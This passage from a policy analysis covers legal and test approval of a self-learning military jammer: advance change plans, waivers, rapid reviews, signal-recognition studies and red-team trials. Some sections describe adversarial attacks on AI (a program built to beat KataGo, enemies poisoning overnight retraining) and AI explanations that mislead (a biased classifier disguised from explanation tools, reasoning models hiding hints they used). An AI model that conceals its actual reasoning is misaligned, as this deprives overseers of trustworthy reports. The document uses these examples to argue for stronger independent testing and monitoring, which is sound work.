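Alternatively, the jammer could learn for a set period, after which engineers freeze the model and review it. The period should depend on how fast the model drifts. If the error rate rises 5% per flight, it will be about 28% above the approved level at a review after five flights, which may be tolerable over open country. However, each aircraft will have learned different things, so a squadron of twelve could bring back twelve models to test.

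A more cautious version of this is to run a learning copy of the model beside the approved copy, which does all the transmitting. Because the learning copy never transmits, it can learn to recognise signals but not whether its responses work.

Officials could also approve the limits of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical software. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans would normally need a new authorisation for a significant change. Congress changed the law in December 2022 so that the company can submit a plan for future changes along with the product. Under the agency's December 2024 final guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. Other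 significant changes still need a new authorisation.

A plan for version D might let the jammer adjust how it responds to emitters that a fixed part of the software has classified as military. The plan would not let the jammer relearn which emitters are military, raise its power ceiling or alter the monitor. Before any adjustment took effect, the jammer would check the new model against 3,000 stored recordings of civilian signals and reject the model if it responded to any of them.

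That check is less reliable if the jammer can submit one new model after another. A bad model that would respond to one civilian signal in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing. If the jammer produced 20 such models during a flight, and their chances of passing were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. The plan should therefore cap the number of attempts per flight, and the aircraft should return to the approved model after landing.

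The medical comparison has limits. Doctors can often check a scan against a biopsy, while a jammer has to estimate whether its response worked, and an enemy will try to make it learn the wrong responses. The Food and Drug Administration is also independent of the companies it regulates, whereas a service that bought version D could write the plan and do most of the assessment itself.

Cyber tools are a closer precedent, because lawyers already review software that changes often. Vestner and Borgesano explain in a Lieber Institute post that forces usually build these tools for a particular operation or target and modify them frequently, sometimes during hostilities. Germany therefore reviews cyber means alongside operational planning and the precautions that the law requires. The same approach could work for an escort jammer supporting one planned raid, since lawyers would know the route and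 most of the likely emitters. A self-protection jammer flies everywhere its aircraft does, so a lawyer can't review each use. Vestner and Borgesano also expect more care with systems that learn than with ordinary cyber tools, because the results are harder to predict.

American cyber practice won't settle the question, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the official who briefed reporters on the 2023 revision, explained that several other policies already governed those capabilities (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

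Of these options, advance approval is best for learning how to respond, provided that the jammer can't change what it classifies as hostile. Learning whom to jam should happen on the ground, because a poor response to an enemy radar mainly endangers the crew, who have accepted some risk, while a mistake about who is hostile endangers people who haven't.

### What the Pentagon can waive

When there is an urgent military need, any official who conducts senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The directive sets no time limit or conditions on a waiver. But like the exemption for non-lethal force, a waiver removes only the senior review. If jamming is already exempt from that review, it doesn't need a waiver.

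A waiver also helps less with software that changes quickly than with a missile. A jammer that entered service under a waiver has never passed a senior review, so on a plain reading of the directive, its next modification would need that review or another waiver, unless an exemption applied. A service that updated the jammer weekly would soon have to return to the deputy secretary.

The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with its rationale, a description of the system and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the defence committees must also be told of any change to the directive within 30 days, so they should learn if the update that President Trump ordered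 in June loosens the "substantially differ" test. Neither rule gives Congress a say beforehand, and an urgent mode could be in use for a month before Congress knew of it.

### Ten-day reviews and interim approvals

The counter-drone memorandum applies to a narrower class of equipment but will probably affect far more decisions. Its ten-day target for legal reviews starts only when lawyers have the information they need, so the trials can take place beforehand. A lawyer who has no error rates for civilian emitters can decline to start the review, although an impatient requester may record that as a delay. If an approving official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

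The memorandum's quick approvals for low or manageable risks may be "interim, conditional, or time-bound". The "or" seems to allow an interim approval with conditions but no end date. ExecutiveGov describes these approvals as a way to let operators use a system while others complete the longer-term paperwork. That is reasonable if only paperwork is missing, but much less so if a test report is missing.

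The memorandum also supports faster frequency clearance through Project Spectrum Strike, software that would automate the coordination and approval of government spectrum use. The software could make jamming safer as well as quicker if it has data on which civilian services are operating nearby, but it could also approve a mistaken request in seconds.

The September text gave a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's unmanned systems programmes a role in coordinating the legal work. According to Vincent, Hegseth's corrected copy of 5 November removes that role, along with a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with the deputy's help. Components must now send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. She mentions no change to the ten-day target or to interim approvals. The new route is probably an administrative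 correction, but reviews now pass through the lawyer for the organisation that wants the equipment fielded quickly, so the general counsel's office should check a sample of them independently.

### Lawyers near the front

Ten days may still be too long for a unit whose jammer stopped working this morning. In a Lieber Institute post on reviews at the tactical edge, army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough imagine that enemy crews put tyres on their tanks and targeting software no longer recognises them. They say forces may need to update such software within hours, but the Army now sends every substantial change to one office at headquarters, which they call a single point of failure.

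One proposal would let lawyers in combat units make preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as a system matures. Under another, headquarters could review a base system once and leave the review of its modifications to lawyers at theatre command, which is responsible for a whole region. A third is a fast-track board at headquarters that uses AI to sort requests by priority.

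The theatre-level proposal suits jammers best. A brigade lawyer knows the mission but is unlikely to have EW engineers, a signal library or a record of the jammer's past errors, and a theatre headquarters can supply these more easily. Headquarters could set the outer limits for version C, and the theatre lawyer could approve retrained models and tighten the limits near a particular town. Only headquarters should be able to widen them, because otherwise the lawyer under the most pressure from commanders would decide how much interference civilians must accept.

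If an AI sorting tool labels a retrained model as a minor update, a lawyer may never review the model, so someone should regularly read a random sample of the cases the tool has labelled minor.

### How fast jamming and its counters change in Ukraine

Supporters of shorter approvals point to the war in Ukraine. Hegseth argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026).

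In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it but only 6% six weeks later, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The Washington Post reported that May that confidential Ukrainian assessments also showed a fall to below 10%, but over months.

Software changes can be faster still. In April 2022 Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, said SpaceX had defeated Russian jamming of its Starlink satellite service with new code a day after reports of the attack. He wanted the American military to be able to do the same.

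The Starlink fix, however, was electronic protection, which helped SpaceX's own terminals keep working and jammed nobody else. An update of that kind needs security and reliability checks but little review of harm to bystanders, so approvers can let it through quickly. A new way of attacking other people's signals needs a fuller review of that harm, even if it arrives in the same software package.

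The Excalibur figures support reviewing quickly, but not skipping review. If a new jamming mode stayed useful for six weeks, a ten-day legal review would take about a quarter of that time, and a 90-day review would end after the mode had stopped being useful. If the mode stayed useful for only two weeks, even ten days would be too long, unless lawyers had already approved the limits and only had to check that the new model stayed inside them.

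Sometimes faster approval would not help. In 2024 Russian forces began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam, so a jammer could not disrupt the drone's control link by learning new behaviour.

These cases are the ones that became famous, so they may not be typical. In them, people adapted equipment over days or weeks, and there is no public evidence that a self-learning jammer did the adapting. The cases are therefore good evidence for quick updates to versions A, B and C, but weak evidence that version D needs to learn in combat. The better argument for D is that a new emitter can kill within a minute. That is too fast for any approval process, so approvers have to do their work before the flight.

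### Mistakes that a hurried approval could miss

If testers, like lawyers, had only ten days, one aircraft flying once a day and meeting 24 civilian radars per flight would provide 240 encounters. That is too few to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below even 1%.

Rapid retraining also gives an enemy a chance to manipulate what a jammer learns. An opponent who knows that engineers retrain a jammer on a night's recordings and release it by morning could transmit signals meant to make friendly or civilian radars look hostile. In a June letter about the directive, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases and airspace in allied countries.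 For a force that depends on its allies' runways, jamming a host nation's airport could do more harm than the delay that would have prevented it.

A fast release can spread one fault to a whole fleet overnight. If 60 aircraft received a model that misread one civilian radar in 12, and each met 24 of them the next day, they would make about 120 mistakes before anyone compared results. If three aircraft flew with it first, they would make about six. Holding back the other 57 for a day has drawbacks, but it is probably the least disruptive protection available to a commander in a hurry.

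### What an emergency approval must still contain

Suppose a new missile radar has helped to shoot down two transports, and a commander wants version C on the remaining aircraft tomorrow. The commander has a strong case, because stored responses have failed and the crews would be in more danger without the new mode. An approver can skip the full trial programme but still insist on a few conditions.

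The approval has to state which aircraft, routes, frequencies and power levels it covers. It should apply only to the threat that justified the urgency, so the mode might compose responses to missile guidance radars and use stored responses for everything else. Engineers can program most of these limits into the independent monitor in an afternoon if they built it properly beforehand. If there is no independent monitor, the approver should confine version C to places where a mistake would affect few civilians.

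An emergency approval needs an expiry date, perhaps 14 days, and should lapse earlier if anyone changes the model. Before renewing it, the approver should review what happened during that period. Otherwise the emergency approval becomes permanent because nobody finds time for the full one.

Someone has to be assigned to monitor the system from the first flight. The White House's June memorandum on military AI defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, so a log that nobody reads doesn't satisfy it. For version C, an engineer would review each day's transmissions, and air traffic control would have a number to call. One confirmed transmission at a civilian radar would suspend the composed responses. This monitoring has to be mandatory. The Pentagon's responsible AI tenets encourage monitoring, but the director of the watchdog's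 October review described them to KJZZ as a memo and "not a department instruction".

Finally, one named person with the authority to refuse has to sign the approval. The signed approval should include a short statement of what the approver didn't know, for example that nobody had tried the mode near an airport or with two aircraft flying together. The commander can then plan around the gaps, and an investigator can later tell an accepted risk from an overlooked one. The approver should also name a deputy who can withdraw the approval at any hour, because the approver may be unavailable when an airport reports a problem.

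## Whether tests and explanations predict behaviour in combat

An official who approves version C assumes that trials predict how it will behave in places where nobody has tried it. If the official also requires explanations, they assume that crews and investigators will use them well. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, but rarely on a jammer.

### Familiar signals in a new setting

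Most of version C's dangerous mistakes would begin with a misidentified signal, so studies of signal recognition are the closest public evidence. Much of that research uses computer-generated signals. *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, 2026), funded by the French defence ministry, tested how well a neural network trained on such signals recognises real transmissions. The network learned to tell apart 24 types of modulation, the patterns in which transmitters vary a signal to carry information. On new examples from the same synthetic collection, it named the right type 61.4% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when signals were strong. On almost three million recordings of the same 24 types, sent between real radios in a shielded test room, its accuracy fell to 23.2%, compared with about 4% for guessing.

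The network had been trained on all those signal types, so the fall in accuracy came mostly from the real equipment and room. Accuracy did not rise clearly with signal strength, which suggests that noise was not the main cause. The room was also an easy test, with little outside interference and nothing moving. Retraining on even a small share of the real recordings helped, and a network first trained on synthetic signals needed fewer of them. Developers can therefore use simulation to train a model, but they need real recordings to measure how often it errs.

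Milder changes also reduce accuracy. In *Deep Meets Classical* (2026), a simulated study, a recognition model was right 56% of the time under the conditions it had trained on. When the researchers added distortions missing from its training, such as fading or a slight frequency error, its accuracy fell to between 32% and 48%. The study leaves over-the-air trials as the next step.

Safak, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers*, name electronic warfare as a use for their model, which identified 32 signal types in over-the-air tests with 91.8% to 93.7% accuracy. The radios were between 25 and 75 centimetres apart, and the team retrained the model at each distance before testing it there. The results show that a model can adapt to a new link when engineers have labelled examples from it, but Version C would have no labelled examples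 from a radar it had not encountered before.

Some researchers are trying to recognise individual transmitters by tiny flaws in their hardware, which might one day help a jammer tell a particular airport's radar from a copy. For *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 radios of the same model and batch in a chamber that absorbs echoes. Their best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 with strong signals, but did little better than guessing when the signal was no stronger than the noise. The training and test pulses came from the same four-second recordings, so the high score is weak evidence that the network would still work a week later. A list of protected transmitters would be useless if the network could not recognise them later. The team recorded the radios again after a day, and again after warming them on a hot plate, but has not yet reported whether a network trained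 on the first day's recordings still recognises them.

Specialists agree that most published work is simulation only, though nobody seems to have counted exactly how much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, reviewed the literature up to January 2026 and found that most reported results still came from simulated data. They describe measured radar data as limited, partly because of secrecy and spectrum rules. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, found that very few papers on recognising radar signals use recordings from experiments. Defence ministries may hold better evidence, but only approvers who have seen it can rely on it, which leaves out a neutral country worried about its airport.

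Published research on adaptive jamming is further still from combat, and the two recent studies closest to the subject concern defence against it. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated radio learned to cope with a jammer over four million steps (20,000 episodes of 200 steps each). The researchers compared it with a radio that never adapts, which is a weak baseline. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated radar that models its opponent, but the opponents were jammers following three sets of rules. These studies show that learning can work in principle, but not how well it would work against an enemy who is also learning. An aircraft in combat would also have far fewer than four million attempts to learn from.

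### Signals nobody has recorded

*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) explains that recognising a known emitter is a different task from detecting an unknown one. An ordinary classifier can only choose among the types it was trained on, so it will label a new civilian radar as whichever known type looks most similar, and that type may be a missile battery.

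*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports a test of whether models could recognise radio signals from five types of drone left out of their training data as unfamiliar. On noisy data, one method detected only 52% to 66% of the unfamiliar signals, depending on the model. After the researchers filtered out much of the noise, the range was 88% to 96%. They also accepted slightly worse recognition of known drones to get a large improvement on unknown ones.

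For version C, that trade would mean that a jammer quicker to call signals unfamiliar would spare more civilian radars but hold back more often against real threats. Even at 88%, it would mistake about one new signal in eight for one it knew. These rates come from drone links, not radars, so nobody should copy them into a safety case, but they are a good reason to test known and unknown emitters separately.

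### New knowledge that overwrites the old

Version D would have an extra problem because a neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, funded by Britain's defence laboratory, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) trained a classifier on 54 kinds of radar signal in ten successive groups. They then scored it on all 54 with a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 100%.

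| How the classifier learned | Score after one pass through each group | Score after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| New signals only, with no protection against forgetting | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Best combination of methods, keeping a small sample of old signals | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| Retraining on all signals so far | 69.8% | 72.5% |

A single pass through the data is the more realistic case for an aircraft that can't store everything it receives. Even the best method lost much of what full retraining would have kept, and the gap remained at every signal strength. The test was also easier than flight, because the classifier was given correct labels and an indication of when a signal was new. A jammer in flight would have to work out both. All the signals were synthetic, though one of the four collections had been transmitted and received by real equipment.

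These results support the earlier suggestion that version D be allowed to learn how to respond while in flight, but learn whom to jam only on the ground, where engineers can retrain it on everything.

### An opponent built to exploit the system

Random trials sample the signals that happen to be present, but an enemy chooses which signals to send. The clearest example of the difference comes from the board game Go. By the early 2020s, programs such as KataGo could beat any human player. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The second program lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo consistently misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then learned the approach and beat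 top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024 a team with several of the same researchers tested three defences: this added training, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Each gave some protection against the old attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program still won roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of their games.

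An enemy would find it harder to discover a weakness in version C than the Go researchers did in their opponent, because they could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy. An air defence crew sees a jammer briefly, can't be sure what it did, and may not survive to try again. But an enemy who recovers a working jammer from a crashed aircraft, or gets one through export sales, can experiment on it for months. A whole fleet may carry the same software, so one discovery could work against every aircraft.

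A clean test record is limited evidence, because the failure rates calculated in the test plan apply only to encounters like those in the trials. A mode that errs once in 1,000 ordinary encounters might err almost every time on one particular signal, and an enemy who found that signal would repeat it. More ordinary trials wouldn't help much because they would hardly ever include that signal, so testers also need people who are trying to make the mode fail.

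### What operational test reports say about the threats

American operational testers have struggled to provide a realistic enemy even for systems that don't learn. The F-35 is the best-known case. The Pentagon's operational test office concluded that outdoor ranges could not present modern air defences in the numbers and variety the jet was meant to face, so the Air Force and Navy had to finish the trials in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland. Formal operational testing began in December 2018, but pilots didn't complete the 64 simulated missions until September 2023.

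The same office complained for several years that the laboratory that prepares and checks the F-35's threat libraries had too few signal generators to reproduce a dense, modern threat. That shortage weakens even tests of version A, where engineers only need to know whether the jet recognises listed signals. Tests of version C would also need simulated threats that react to the jet, as enemy operators would.

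Outsiders can learn little from public reports about whether tests predict behaviour in combat. The favourable assessment of the Angry Kitten pod, for example, came with no published error rates. Since 2021 the office has kept some of its findings in a restricted version of its annual report. The public summaries mainly cover whether equipment protects the aircraft and works reliably, and rarely if ever cover how often it disturbed civilians.

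At a workshop in 2022, Jane Pinelis, then responsible for AI assurance at the Pentagon, called operational tests of autonomous systems very difficult and favoured smaller, more frequent tests in many settings. Another participant asked how anyone could test a large system whose behaviour changes as its adversary changes, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). A National Academies committee later found that the behaviour of many AI models on corrupted data is poorly understood in theory, and that these models often fail in brittle, unintuitive ways.

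### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations have a mixed record in experiments. In a series published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow them. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, probably because they had too much to look at.

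Explanations do help when they make an answer quicker to check. In five studies with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to solve mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made the AI's route easy to check. A jammer's reasons are hard to make checkable in this way, because a crew member can't see whether a pulse came from a missile radar as easily as whether a line runs through a wall.

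Similarly, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Explanations from the AI made no reliable difference.

There is less evidence from military tasks. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated combat task with an aid that identified friendly soldiers but could only label everyone else "unknown". Half the participants learned how reliable the aid was, and they relied on it more appropriately than the others did. This was a small study of rifle fire, but it supports the easy step of telling crews and commanders the error rate to expect where they are going.

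In a logic-puzzle experiment, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were useful, so results from unhurried volunteers may not carry over to a cockpit. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that forced 199 participants to think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by committing to an answer first. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but liked these designs less. A headquarters with a minute to decide about drones over a town could use such a step, but a crew with 0.8 seconds could not.

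In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for that classification were too broad, and that Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The operators had about a minute to decide. A display showing how little evidence supported the classification might have made them hesitate, but their training would still have pushed them to fire.

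### Whether explanations match what the model computed

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. One common kind of explanation is a heat map that highlights the parts of an image or signal that supposedly led to a decision. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's values with random numbers and found that some methods still produced nearly the same map, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately biased classifier that looked harmless when examined with two popular explanation tools. A supplier under pressure to pass a legal review might be tempted to disguise a system's behaviour in the same way.

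Written explanations have similar faults. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in questions it gave to AI models that write out their reasoning. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in that reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, and a signal classifier doesn't normally write prose. But a manufacturer could easily add a language model that gives fluent explanations of the classifier's decisions, and a lawyer shouldn't treat those explanations as evidence of how the classifier made them.

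The engineers' method of altering one feature of a recording until the label changes is more trustworthy because it shows directly how the classifier responds, but it covers only the features they think to alter.

### Requirements the evidence supports now

The case for an independent monitor still holds. Its limits on frequency, power and duration don't depend on recognising signals, so they still apply when the model meets an unfamiliar signal or has forgotten a known one. Limits that rely on the model to recognise a civilian radar deserve much less confidence.

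Approvers also have good reason to demand error rates measured on real recordings that the developer has never held, made on different days with different receivers. Given the results of the recognition studies, it is unsafe to base an approval on an error rate from simulation alone. Simulation is still useful for finding faults, and a mode that fails in simulation should go no further.

Crew prediction, honest error rates and a tested stop control have the best support among the explanation requirements set out earlier for each role. Replay is worth requiring for accident investigation whether or not it improves decisions. Engineers have to build the recording in from the start because, as one tester told the 2022 workshop, adding instruments to an AI component afterwards might change how it operates. The evidence does not support requiring the jammer to display its reasons before each response.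 Such a display would be too slow against a missile, might not match the computation behind the response, and could make the crew worse at catching errors.

### A trial that could settle the rest

Nobody has shown publicly how quickly an intelligent opponent could defeat version C's limits or its protection, and nobody has tested explanations on aircrew who are busy defending an aircraft with an autonomous jammer. One trial could address both questions if an organisation outside the programme ran the opposing side.

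The tests could stay in a laboratory, with the jammer connected by cable so that nothing radiates. Developers wouldn't see the signals beforehand. Crews wouldn't know which runs involved the opposing team, and scorers wouldn't know whether version A or version C had produced each transmission.

| Part of the trial | Set-up | Result that would change an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threats | Recorded military and civilian signals, some from types missing from the training data | Version C protects the aircraft no better than A, so its extra risk buys nothing |
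| Opponent who only watches | The team sees the jammer's transmissions for three months | Errors against civilian signals multiply, so C should fly only where few civilians could be affected |
| Opponent with a copy | The team has the jammer itself, as if from a wreck | C fails only in this part, so the loss of an aircraft over enemy territory should suspend the mode |
| Repair | Engineers fix what the team found, and a new team tries again | The new team succeeds as easily, so retraining alone is not an adequate remedy |
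| Crew displays | Crews see the jammer's state, its state and error rate, or both with reasons | Reasons help crews catch more errors without delaying them, so they belong on the display |

The last part needs more people than such trials usually have. Suppose crews catch 60% of planted errors with the plainest display, and the service would pay to show reasons only if they raised that to 75%. Testers would need about 150 planted errors per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each crew saw five errors among 95 correct identifications, the trial would need at least 30 crews per display, or 90 in all. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same crew tend to be similar. Planting errors more often would reduce the number of crews needed, but they would soon expect mistakes and look harder than they would on a real flight.

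The opposing team's budget has to be independent of the programme office, because a team that works for that office has an incentive to avoid results that would delay the jammer. In the United States, the operational test office is the obvious organiser, though it has about half the staff it had in early 2025.
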